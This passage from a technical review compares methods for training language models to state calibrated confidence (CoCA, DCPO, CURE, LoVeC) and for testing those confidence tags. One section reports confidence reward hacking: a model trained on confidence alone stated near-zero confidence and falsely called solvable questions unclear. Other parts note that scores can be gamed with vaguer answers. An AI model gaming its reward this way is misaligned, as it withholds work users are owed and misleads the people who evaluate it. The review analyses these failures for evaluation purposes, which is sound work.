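| | Brier score | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
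| Joint | Accuracy | 52.8% | 77.4% | 29.2% |
| | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| | ECE | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | Brier score | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The joint reward's slight apparent advantage on mathematics comes mainly from the two small AIME sets. Three extra correct answers on AIME 2025 account for 2.5 points of the 2.85-point difference in accuracy. On the larger sets, the segmented reward had the higher AUROC, with 0.66 versus 0.50 on GSM8K and 0.86 versus 0.73 on MATH-500.

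The difference is clearest on code, where the joint model's confidence hardly separated right programs from wrong ones. On factual questions, the segmented reward gave a higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.64), but the joint reward gave a higher one on SimpleQA (0.74 against 0.67), where both models answered fewer than 4% of the questions correctly.

Using separate advantages for the confidence and the answer doesn't fully protect the answer's accuracy, because the same model writes both and writes the confidence first. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with CoCA solved 46.7% of the code problems. With accuracy-only training, the model solved 57.2% when it wasn't asked for its confidence and 39.0% when it was, so the output format probably caused much of CoCA's loss in accuracy.

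### When confidence training comes last

Li and colleagues also tried training for a full epoch on accuracy and then for another on confidence alone. During the second epoch, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When given a question about which value of x makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, the model output a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context, although the question is complete and the answer is −2. In another case, it output a confidence of 0.005 and described a solvable trigonometry problem as unclear.

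A model that never answers can always earn the maximum confidence reward by stating 0, which is another case of confidence reward hacking. On a question with a 60% success rate, even a model that states exactly 0.6 loses 0.03 on average with eight samples (0.6 × 0.4 / 8), because the observed rate varies. A real model loses more, since it must also estimate how hard each question is. CoCA's joint optimization keeps the answer reward active throughout training, so evasive answers still reduce the model's total reward.

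### The same separation with confidence after the answer

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use separate advantages in a system called DCPO, which states its confidence after the answer. The confidence can therefore depend on the answer, and so does its target:

target = λ × p̂ + (1 − λ) × z

With 5 of 8 answers correct and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target.

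The reward's use of an absolute difference is a weakness. If the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it maximizes this reward by always stating the median target, 0.81, although only 62.5% of its answers are right. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to calibrated confidence, but the theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which their reward is not.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

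| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separation from DCPO doubled its ECE and lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points. However, RLCR also applies one reward to the whole output, and its ECE was only slightly higher than that of the full DCPO. The poor calibration of DCPO without separation must therefore be partly due to its own reward. The evidence that separation improves accuracy is stronger, because both systems with a single reward scored about four points below the full DCPO.

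Ma and colleagues explain this loss by proving that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Confident solutions tend to be right more often, so a model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer of them, but this also lowers its accuracy.

Their published gradient holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes, and this matters. Suppose half of a model's solutions are of a careful kind, right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.95, and half are of a hasty kind, right 40% of the time with a confidence of 0.75. The average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy 0.60. If the careful share falls to 30%, confidence drops to 0.81 but accuracy drops to 0.52, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.29. For a squared gap, once the change in accuracy counts too, the two gradients conflict only if

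Cov(z, c) > Var(z)

This cannot happen when c is between 0 and 1. Accuracy did fall in the experiments, but noise in the shared advantage or RLCR's small reward for improving on hard problems may explain that better.

### CURE: calibration first, then facts with the confidence masked

CURE separates the two goals in time as well as by token. Liu and Wang train it in three stages:

1. **Feasibility.** Supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 corrected examples teaches the format. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant to the question, checkable on their own and consistent with the model's reasoning.
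2. **Calibration.** DPO trains the model on the pairs with corrected confidence.
3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This advantage applies only to the tokens of the claims. The program masks the confidence values and the reasoning about confidence, so these tokens have no part in the update.

Liu and Wang compared this order with several alternatives, all starting from the same model after the feasibility stage. These are the results on FactBench with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

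| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO, 4 samples per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint GRPO, 8 samples | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint GRPO, 16 samples | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint GRPO, 16 samples, weighted Brier | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Calibration-only GRPO, 16 samples, weighted Brier | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
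| DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then factuality GRPO | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Joint GRPO made the claims more accurate but hardly improved how well the confidence values ranked true claims above false ones. About 95% of the values exceeded 0.9, whether the claims were true or not.

The joint reward for an output is:

reward = Σ [z_k + 1 − (z_k − c_k)² − ε]

For a claim tagged 0.9, with ε = 0.6, this gives 1.39 if the claim is true and −0.41 if it is false. Replacing a false claim with a true one gains 1.80, while lowering the confidence of a false claim from 0.9 to 0.5 gains only 0.56. The easiest way to raise the reward is to write more true claims and stay confident about all of them. In Liu and Wang's training curves, the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the factuality part, which fits this explanation.

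DPO avoids the problem by keeping the claims the same within each pair. It raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE barely changed and the Brier score got worse, so the "calibration" stage improved discrimination rather than calibration in the strict sense. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC, arguing that a model can get a good ECE or Brier score by always stating its average accuracy.

Every system in the table has a worse Brier score than the 0.132 that would result from assigning every claim a confidence of 84.4%, the final accuracy. Either the confidence values are poor probability estimates, or the accuracy covers only the claims that passed CURE's confidence filter while the Brier score covers all of them. In both cases, a developer should use labeled claims to rescale the values before applying a cutoff.

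In the factuality stage, AUROC rose again on FactBench and rose from 0.656 to 0.669 on LongFact, but fell slightly on biographies, from 0.688 to 0.676. Masking stops the reward from acting directly on the confidence tokens, but they can still change because the same parameters generate both them and the claims. The results suggest this side effect was small.

The gain from DPO also varied. On LongFact, AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.598 during the feasibility training, and DPO only restored it to 0.656.

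### Does GRPO teach discrimination?

LoVeC recommends GRPO for developers with enough computing power, but CURE concludes that GRPO's signal is too weak to calibrate individual claims, even when calibration is the only goal.

CURE and LoVeC agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In CURE's table, calibration-only GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.157 to 0.136, matching the full three-stage system. In LoVeC, DPO ranked the sentences of a fixed text slightly better than GRPO did on all three datasets with Llama. The papers mainly disagree about whether GRPO improves discrimination at all.

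Different metrics cannot fully explain the difference in results, since both papers report AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on TriviaQA, where AUROC was 56.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 69.2% after GRPO and 71.2% after DPO. In CURE, calibration-only GRPO left AUROC practically unchanged (60.5% before, 60.2% after).

The two experiments differ in many other ways:

| | LoVeC | CURE |
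|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence | Atomic claim |
| Label | Grade from 0 to 10 | True or false |
| Calibration reward | Log | Brier, weighted in the calibration-only test |
| Text before the confidence | The sentence itself | Reasoning that already discusses and states the confidence |
| Model before GRPO | Fine-tuned on tagged sentences | Fine-tuned on corrected examples, then trained for feasibility |
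| Metrics | Brier, ECE-M, Spearman | Brier, ECE, AUROC |

The reward probably explains part of joint GRPO's failure. In LoVeC's reward, replacing a false sentence tagged 9 with a true one gains 15.2, and lowering the false sentence's tag to 5 gains 9.8. Replacing the sentence therefore gains about one and a half times as much as lowering its tag, compared with more than three times as much in CURE's joint reward. But without the correctness term, CURE's ratio is also about one and a half (0.80 to 0.56, before weighting), so the ratio cannot explain why calibration-only GRPO also failed.

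In that test, Liu and Wang weighted the squared errors so that the rarer false claims would count more. If 80 of 100 claims are true, their formula gives each false claim about 3.9 times the weight of a true one. For a claim with an 80% chance of being true, the model then maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.51, so the reward isn't proper. The weighting distorts the scale of the confidence values, but in theory it preserves their order and shouldn't reduce AUROC.

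The long reasoning is a more plausible cause. In LoVeC, the confidence number comes directly after the sentence, whereas in CURE the model first explains how sure it is and bases the number on that explanation. To lower the number, GRPO has to change the explanation using one advantage spread over many tokens. DPO had an easier task because a larger model that could see the fact-check results had already rewritten the explanation. CURE's comparison of DPO with GRPO therefore also compares detailed corrections with a single score. AUROC rose slightly when joint GRPO went from 4 to 16 samples, which suggests that noise contributed too.

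Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage may also affect calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with a log reward to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells. ECE fell from 0.292 with standard GRPO to 0.036 without the division, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

A small example shows the mechanism. An event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model states 0.7 in one sample and 0.9 in the other. Both samples are scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, 0.9 earns slightly more; if it doesn't, 0.9 earns much less. The average advantage of stating 0.9 is:

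without division: 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077

with division: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

The division makes a small gain count as much as a large loss, so the model learns to favor the value that gets the higher reward more often, even though its average reward is lower.

LoVeC also divides by the standard deviation and still became well calibrated. Its samples contain different sentences with different grades, and each reward is an average over several sentences, so the samples in a group don't all share one outcome. This may weaken the bias, but Zhang and colleagues did not test GRPO without the division.

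No experiment found so far isolates any of these differences between LoVeC and CURE. A useful experiment would train the same model on the same sentences and labels, once with a single advantage for the whole output and once with a separate advantage for each tag. If a tag has only eleven possible values, a developer could also compute its expected reward by weighting the reward for each value by its probability, which would remove the sampling noise from the tag's training signal.

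## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

Most of the results so far compare training methods, but someone deciding whether to accept a finished model needs to know whether its tags are accurate on the questions its users will ask. The tester needs labeled statements from questions not used for training or rescaling, and should set the pass marks before looking at the results. In the earlier example, where a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, a reasonable pass mark is that more than 75% of the statements at each accepted tag value are true.

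### The model's own text and fixed text

Free-form tagging tests the model as users will meet it, but the model also chooses which statements to make. Suppose its easy statements are 95% likely to be true and its hard ones 60%, and that it states exactly these values. The table shows what happens if training only makes it write more easy statements:

| | Half easy, half hard | 90% easy, 10% hard |
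|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.775 | 0.915 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The Brier score falls by more than half and AUROC gets slightly worse because the mix of statements has changed. The model assigns the same confidence to each kind of statement as before.

Iterative tagging removes this effect because every model tags the same sentences. In LoVeC, the untrained model writes them. Zhang and colleagues tested their Llama models both ways (values in percent):

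| Dataset | Text | ECE-M, GRPO | ECE-M, DPO | Spearman, GRPO | Spearman, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | Fixed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| | Own | 8.2 | 5.4 | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| Bios | Fixed | 4.2 | 7.3 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| | Own | 11.1 | 6.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| PopQA | Fixed | 6.2 | 1.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| | Own | 5.1 | 4.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

DPO ranks sentences better than GRPO on all three datasets when the models are tested on fixed text, but GRPO does better when they are tested on their own text. Most of these differences are about one point or less, so they could be noise. The change in GRPO's calibration is less likely to be noise. Its ECE-M on WildHallu is more than three times as high on its own text as on fixed text, and on Bios it rises from 4.2% to 11.1%. Testing only on fixed text would have made GRPO seem much better calibrated than it would be for users.

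Fixed text also contains mistakes that the model might never make itself. Testing on fixed text is right for a product that tags existing documents, but a chatbot's users may never encounter those mistakes. The decision to accept a model for a chatbot should be based on the free-form result, which the fixed-text result helps to explain.

To compare two models, a tester can have each write answers with confidence tags, remove the tags, and have both models tag both sets of answers. If model A's tags are better on both sets, A is the better judge. If both models score well on A's answers and badly on B's, A writes statements that are easier to judge.

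A prompt can also specify what an answer must cover and leave the wording to the model. The benchmark in *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has about 4,000 such prompts on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. One example is a request to introduce *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. Each required point has its own short question and a reference answer from Wikidata. *UNCLE* tests hedges expressed in words, but the same prompts would work for numerical tags. The tester should count a missing point as a failure, or the model could still improve its score by leaving out the hard ones.

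### Calibration and discrimination together

Zhang and colleagues also tested LoVeC on TriviaQA, where each question has a short answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained and tested their system on the same dataset.

| System | Base model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoVeC, SFT | Llama-3-8B | 0.020 | 0.563 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.063 | 0.692 |
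| LoVeC, DPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.069 | 0.712 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.148 | 0.907 |

The supervised LoVeC model has the best ECE in the table. Its tags match its accuracy on average, but they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The match may be a coincidence, since the same model's ECE-M on PopQA was about 26%. The Qwen model in the last row has the worst ECE but the best AUROC, and rescaling could fix much of its calibration. A tester should therefore reject a model with a low AUROC even if its ECE is good, and try rescaling before rejecting a model whose only problem is a high ECE.

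AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a model tags every statement about famous people 9 and every statement about obscure people 4. If 90 of 100 statements about famous people are true and 40 of 100 about obscure people are true, AUROC over all 200 is 0.77, even though the tags don't separate true statements from false ones within either group. Someone reading one biography would see the same tag beside every sentence. It is therefore worth computing AUROC within answers as well, by comparing each true statement only with false ones from the same answer.

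### How bins and sample size move ECE

Suppose a model tags 100 statements 0.8 and another 100 statements 1.0, and 90 in each group are true. With five bins of equal width, 0.8 lies exactly on a boundary:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| Five, with 0.8 in the upper bin | 0 |
| Five, with 0.8 in the lower bin | 0.10 |
| One per tag value | 0.10 |

In the first row, the two groups share a bin and their errors, which are in opposite directions, cancel, so the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.9.

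The formula in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts a confidence value on the boundary between two bins into the lower one. Applied literally, it also drops every statement with a confidence of 0, because the lowest bin excludes 0. This would matter for LoVeC, whose scale includes 0.

Real models have the same problem because they state so few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU exam questions. Switching between 10 and 20 bins changed its ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms.

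For confidence tags from 0 to 10, it is simplest to use one bin per tag value. For continuous values, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Sample size matters even for a perfect model. Take one that uses the tags 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, each exactly right in the long run. Chance alone gives it an average ECE of:

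| Statements in the test | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 |

A pass mark of 0.03 would therefore reject this model more often than not in a test with 500 statements. The tester can calculate the equivalent figure for any model by keeping its real tags and drawing random true/false labels, so that a statement tagged 0.8 has an 80% chance of being labelled true. An observed ECE higher than 95% of the values from 1,000 such simulations is good evidence of miscalibration.

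This simulation treats statements as independent, but statements from the same answer are not. To compute confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole answers. LoVeC's Bios test covers only 183 people, so its effective sample size is smaller than its count of roughly 1,100 sentences. Zhang and colleagues give no intervals for their results, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues do.

### What training did to the content

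A model can improve its scores by writing less informative text, so the tester should compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues did this for Llama on WildHallu:

| Model | Words per answer | Factuality | Semantic diversity | Vocabulary richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 134.3 | 0.72 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| SFT | 132.3 | 0.73 | 0.537 | 0.574 |
| GRPO | 130.6 | 0.73 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
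| DPO | 133.5 | 0.74 | 0.540 | 0.534 |

Semantic diversity measures how much the sentences of an answer differ in meaning, and vocabulary richness is the share of distinct words. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers for each reinforcement learning method and found no repetition loops or copied prompts. They conclude that training did not reduce diversity or vocabulary. That conclusion is fair for GRPO, but both measures fell after DPO, with vocabulary richness down 7%.

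These figures rule out a collapse into very short or repetitive answers, but they don't show whether the model became vaguer. "She was born in Turin on 12 March 1904" and "She was born in Italy in the early twentieth century" have similar lengths, and both can get a grade of 10, but the second is less useful and much easier to get right. A model could also put fewer facts into each sentence and fill the space with general praise.

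A better check splits the answers into atomic claims and counts them. It also measures recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Suppose the list for one topic has 40 facts and all the true claims are on it:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 30 | 20 |
| True claims | 22 | 16 |
| Factuality | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Factuality improved, but the reader learned six fewer true facts. Liu and Wang measured CURE's recall against the reference facts in FactRBench, and a developer can measure recall for sentence tags against a similar list. The list should contain specific values, such as a full date of birth, so that a vague claim doesn't count as a match.

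Results from UNCLE show that testing only the facts a model doesn't know can make training look much more successful than it was. Yang and colleagues asked each model every short question five times and treated a fact as known if at least one answer was correct. They then trained Llama-3-8B on other data to hedge in long answers. The share of unknown facts that it marked as uncertain rose from 1% to 41%, but the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. Across both kinds of fact, the share it handled properly barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

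Numerical tags should cause less of this damage than hedges because they leave the doubtful fact in the text, but only a recall test can confirm this.

### Other topics and short answers

A large training set doesn't guarantee good calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) varied the amount of training data for a model that makes decisions instead of writing text. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth, but it didn't fall steadily as the data grew. The differences were about as large as those between repeated training runs. The paper recommends checking calibration on held-out data from the setting where the model will be used.

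LoVeC was trained only on WildHallu, so Bios and PopQA test its transfer to other topics. The Llama models transferred well, but Gemma's results on fixed text were more mixed. After DPO, Gemma's ECE-M was 1.3% on WildHallu, 7.3% on Bios and 13.2% on PopQA. Its Spearman correlation was better on the new datasets, at 75.2% on Bios and 65.3% on PopQA compared with 51.8% on WildHallu. Bios mixes famous and obscure people by design, which probably makes its sentences easier to rank. The unfamiliar topics seem to have affected the scale of the tags more than their order, so rescaling on labeled statements from the new topic should help.

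TriviaQA tests transfer to short answers. LoVeC's AUROC there is well below Rewarding Doubt's, but LoVeC had about 5,600 training examples from WildHallu, whereas Rewarding Doubt had 174,000 from TriviaQA itself and went through them twice. Away from TriviaQA, Rewarding Doubt does worse as well:

| Test | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
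| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |

Much of its lead on TriviaQA may therefore come from training on the same kind of question, although the other two datasets are multiple-choice and may be harder to judge. On CommonsenseQA, training improved the ranking but left the ECE as bad as before.

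The two papers' TriviaQA tests also seem to differ. Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 69.3% and an AUROC of 50.0% for prompted confidence. That AUROC would fit a model that was certain of every answer. If so, only about 31% of its answers were marked correct, whereas Bani-Harouni and colleagues report 63% for the same base model. The self-consistency baseline's AUROC also differs, at 73.4% in one paper and 82.1% in the other. A fair comparison would test both trained models on the same questions and mark their answers the same way.

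In UNCLE, training Llama on long answers raised the share of facts it handled properly in short answers from 55.8% to 65.0%, slightly more than training on short answers did (63.7%). Training on short answers barely changed the result for long ones (50.5% against 50.7%). Yang and colleagues suggest that long answers are harder because they mix facts of varying certainty. Good results on trivia questions may therefore not carry over to paragraphs.

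### Several turns and several languages

In a conversation, the evidence changes from turn to turn. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models a series of hints about an answer, such as a secret city, and measured each model's confidence in its guess after every hint. They measured calibration error with InfoECE, which compares average confidence with average accuracy at each stage of the conversation. For prompted confidence, InfoECE was mostly between 40% and 80%. Llama-3.1-8B guessed the city correctly only 14.5% of the time and had an InfoECE of 75%.

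InfoECE has the same weakness as ECE, since a model that stated the average accuracy for each stage would score perfectly. A tester should also measure AUROC at each stage.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, replacing a real hint with an empty exchange that asked whether this was a valid hint and answered yes. The model learns nothing from this exchange, so its confidence should stay the same. One measure of confidence was the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to "true" when shown its guess. On the city game, this rose from 74% to 85% after the placebo, slightly more than after a real hint (83%). Another measure, the probability that the hints were sufficient to settle the answer, fell from 14% to 3% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This fall is also an error, because an empty exchange doesn't weaken the earlier hints, although the researchers regard it as evidence that the measure tracks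 information.

None of these models was trained to state confidence, so the results do not show how LoVeC's tags would behave over several turns. A tester could easily apply the placebo test to the tags by inserting an empty exchange before a request and checking whether the tags on the same fixed sentences change.

The multi-turn study does not cover multiple languages, and LoVeC's benchmarks are in English. A developer whose users speak other languages could translate a set of questions, have the model answer them in each language, and compare the share of true statements at each tag value. If 80% of statements tagged 8 are true in English but only 60% in Swahili, each language needs its own correction. The fact-checker's accuracy also needs to be checked in each language, since it may make more mistakes in some than in others.

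### Whether the training fact-checker also marked the test

GPT-4o graded both the training and the test sentences for LoVeC's SFT and DPO models, so any GPT-4o errors these models learned would raise their test scores. The GRPO model's good results are more independent of GPT-4o, because it learned from grades by a copy of Llama. But both graders used the same search results and would share any errors caused by missing or misleading pages.

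Replacing GPT-4o's grades with Llama's in DPO training nearly doubled the ECE-M on fixed text. Llama may be the worse grader, but GPT-4o also graded this test, so the model trained on its grades may have benefited from learning its grading tendencies. Having Llama grade the same test sentences would help separate these explanations. If each model scored better under the grader used in its training, those tendencies would be part of the explanation. Determining which model is better calibrated would require human labels.

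Using reference answers avoids some of these problems but can introduce others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its word-overlap F1 score against an accepted answer is above 0.5. If the accepted answer is "George W. Bush" and the model writes "George H. W. Bush", the F1 score is 0.86, so the answer counts as correct even though it names a different president.

LoVeC's comparison of GPT-4o with human annotators covers only about 28 sentences per grade on average, and it doesn't test the tags themselves. An audit for accepting a model should compare the tags with human labels directly:

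1. Draw statements at random within each tag value, with extra ones near the cutoff that the product will use.
2. Hide the tags and the fact-checker's grades from the annotators, and let them search beyond the pages that the fact-checker used.
3. Have two people label each statement independently and a third settle disagreements.
4. Calculate the share of true statements at each tag value from the human labels, and compare it with the fact-checker's share.

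The human labels can also correct the larger automatic test. Suppose the fact-checker marks 86% of 1,000 statements tagged 8 as true. In a random sample of 100, it marks 85 as true, while the annotators accept 78. They reject eight that it accepted and accept one that it rejected. The corrected share is:

0.86 + (0.78 − 0.85) = 0.79

The 95% margin is about 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the 100 human labels alone. The fact-checker's figure made the model look underconfident, but the corrected figure is close to the model's tag of 0.8. The interval runs from 0.73 to 0.85, which includes the pass mark of 75%, so the result is still undecided. With 300 human labels and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would shrink to about 0.04, which would put the lower end of the interval right at the pass mark.

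## Comparison with repeated sampling, token probabilities and outside fact-checking

A developer can also get confidence values without training the model to write them, by comparing several answers to the same request, reading the model's token probabilities, or looking up each claim in an outside source. Training the model to write confidence tags is worthwhile only if the tags are more accurate than these methods or cheaper to run.

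### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency is based on the assumption that a model's answers vary less when it has learned a fact than when it is guessing. For a question with a short answer, the method samples several answers and uses the share that match the most common one as the confidence. If seven of ten answers give 1904 as a composer's birth year, the confidence in 1904 is 0.7.

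Paragraphs rarely match word for word, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, compare meanings instead. LUQ comes from the same Cambridge group as LoVeC and works in four steps:

1. The model writes the answer that the user will see, then about ten further answers to the same request, sampled at random for variety.
2. The program splits the first answer into sentences.
3. For every sentence and every further answer, a small language model called DeBERTa estimates the probability that the answer supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
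4. The sentence's score is the average, over the further answers, of P(support) / (P(support) + P(contradiction)).

For example, a model might falsely state that a dopamine deficiency causes Stiff Person Syndrome. If two of ten further answers repeat this claim (0.95 each), seven give antibodies as the cause instead (0.05 each) and one gives no cause (0.5), the sentence's score is the average, 0.275, which is suitably low for a false claim.

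The formula ignores the probability of "neither", which can distort the score when the other answers leave a detail out. If DeBERTa gives 0.02 to support, 0.97 to neither and 0.01 to contradiction, the score is 0.67, although the answer doesn't mention the detail. Using P(support) alone would give 0.02, which is too low for a true but rarely mentioned fact. Agreement scores therefore depend partly on which facts the model happens to include, and there is no reason to expect 70% of sentences that score 0.7 to be true. Zhang, Liu and colleagues state that they aim to rank answers, not to calibrate the scores.

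The LUQ paper tested this ranking on whole biographies. The correlation between LUQ's uncertainty and factuality was −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where −1 would be perfect. It was −0.60 for GPT-4, the most accurate model in the test, whose uncertainty scores were nearly all low and so differed little from one biography to another. These models date from 2023, but the pattern suggests agreement may be less informative for today's stronger models.

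More samples don't always improve calibration. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, repeated sampling gave worse calibration than a single pass in some results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. A few inconsistent samples are enough to lower the confidence in a correct answer.

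### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread. The program samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in a group g is its probability p(g), and the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1904 in various wordings, two give 1905 and one gives 1910. With natural logarithms, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed. The entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so it is 0.80 whether the answer shown to the user is 1904 or 1910.

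When the answer is a paragraph, another language model splits it into claims and turns each claim into a question. The original model answers each question several times, and the program computes the entropy of those answers. This gives an uncertainty value for each claim but needs far more queries than LUQ.

More complicated sampling methods may not give better results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many sampling methods on long answers. Checking whether additional sampled answers support each claim worked as well as more complicated claim-level methods, or better. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

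Zhang and colleagues compare LoVeC with the sentence version of LUQ and leave out methods that need a separate model to extract claims. In the original LUQ experiments, a version that used ChatGPT to split answers into claims consistently did better than the sentence version. LoVeC's main baseline is therefore a good sampling method, but probably not the best one.

### LoVeC against LUQ

The fairest comparison uses fixed text, where every method scores the same sentences. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages. For self-consistency, Zhang and colleagues compared each sentence with ten other answers.

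| Dataset | Measure | Self-consistency | LUQ | LoVeC, GRPO | LoVeC, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | Brier score | 16.5 | 14.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| | ECE-M | 24.3 | 21.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| | Spearman correlation | 47.8 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Bios | Brier score | 20.3 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| | ECE-M | 26.5 | 29.5 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| | Spearman correlation | 58.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| PopQA | Brier score | 17.3 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
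| | ECE-M | 21.6 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| | Spearman correlation | 56.8 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 63.1 |

GRPO's advantage over LUQ is almost entirely in calibration. Its ECE-M is about an eighth to a quarter of LUQ's, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points higher, which could easily be noise. DPO ranks the sentences somewhat better, with leads of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 points.

When the models write their own text, GRPO and DPO beat LUQ in Spearman correlation by 4 to 6 points on WildHallu and Bios, and by at most half a point on PopQA. However, Zhang and colleagues use the same LUQ figures for both comparisons, so the larger leads may come partly from sentences that are easier to rank.

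Gemma's results are similar except on PopQA with fixed text, where the GRPO model had an ECE-M of 18.1%, worse than LUQ's 15.1%. The claim that LoVeC beats LUQ on every measure for both models is therefore slightly too strong.

### What rescaling could do for LUQ

LoVeC's models learned the fact-checker's scale from thousands of graded answers, while LUQ's scores have not been adjusted to that scale. A developer with the labels to train LoVeC could also use them to rescale LUQ's scores, which would leave their ranking essentially unchanged.

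The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If ECE-M is read as the average gap between score and grade over bins, shifting the scores in each bin by that bin's gap removes the mean squared gap from the Brier score. A mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the reduction is at least ECE-M squared:

| | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ, raw Brier score | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
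| Smallest reduction from rescaling | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.054 |
| LUQ after rescaling, at most | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.113 |

By this estimate, rescaling would close at least half of the gap on WildHallu, three quarters on Bios and all of it on PopQA. It would be a little less effective on new sentences and would need refitting for each new topic, whereas LoVeC's Llama models kept most of their calibration on Bios and PopQA without relabeling. Much of LoVeC's published advantage therefore comes from comparing a method that used labels with one that didn't, but LoVeC still transfers better and, above all, takes less computation to run.

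### Token probabilities from the same pass

A program can also estimate confidence from the probabilities the model computes while writing. This takes a single pass and adds no tokens.

The simplest version averages token entropy over the whole answer, which can hide a doubtful detail. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens. The model is nearly sure of 29 of them, with an entropy of 0.1 each, but the first digit of a year has an entropy of 2.5. The average is 0.18. A second answer with an entropy of 0.18 at every token has the same average. The highest average over any three neighboring tokens is 0.90 for the first answer and 0.18 for the second.

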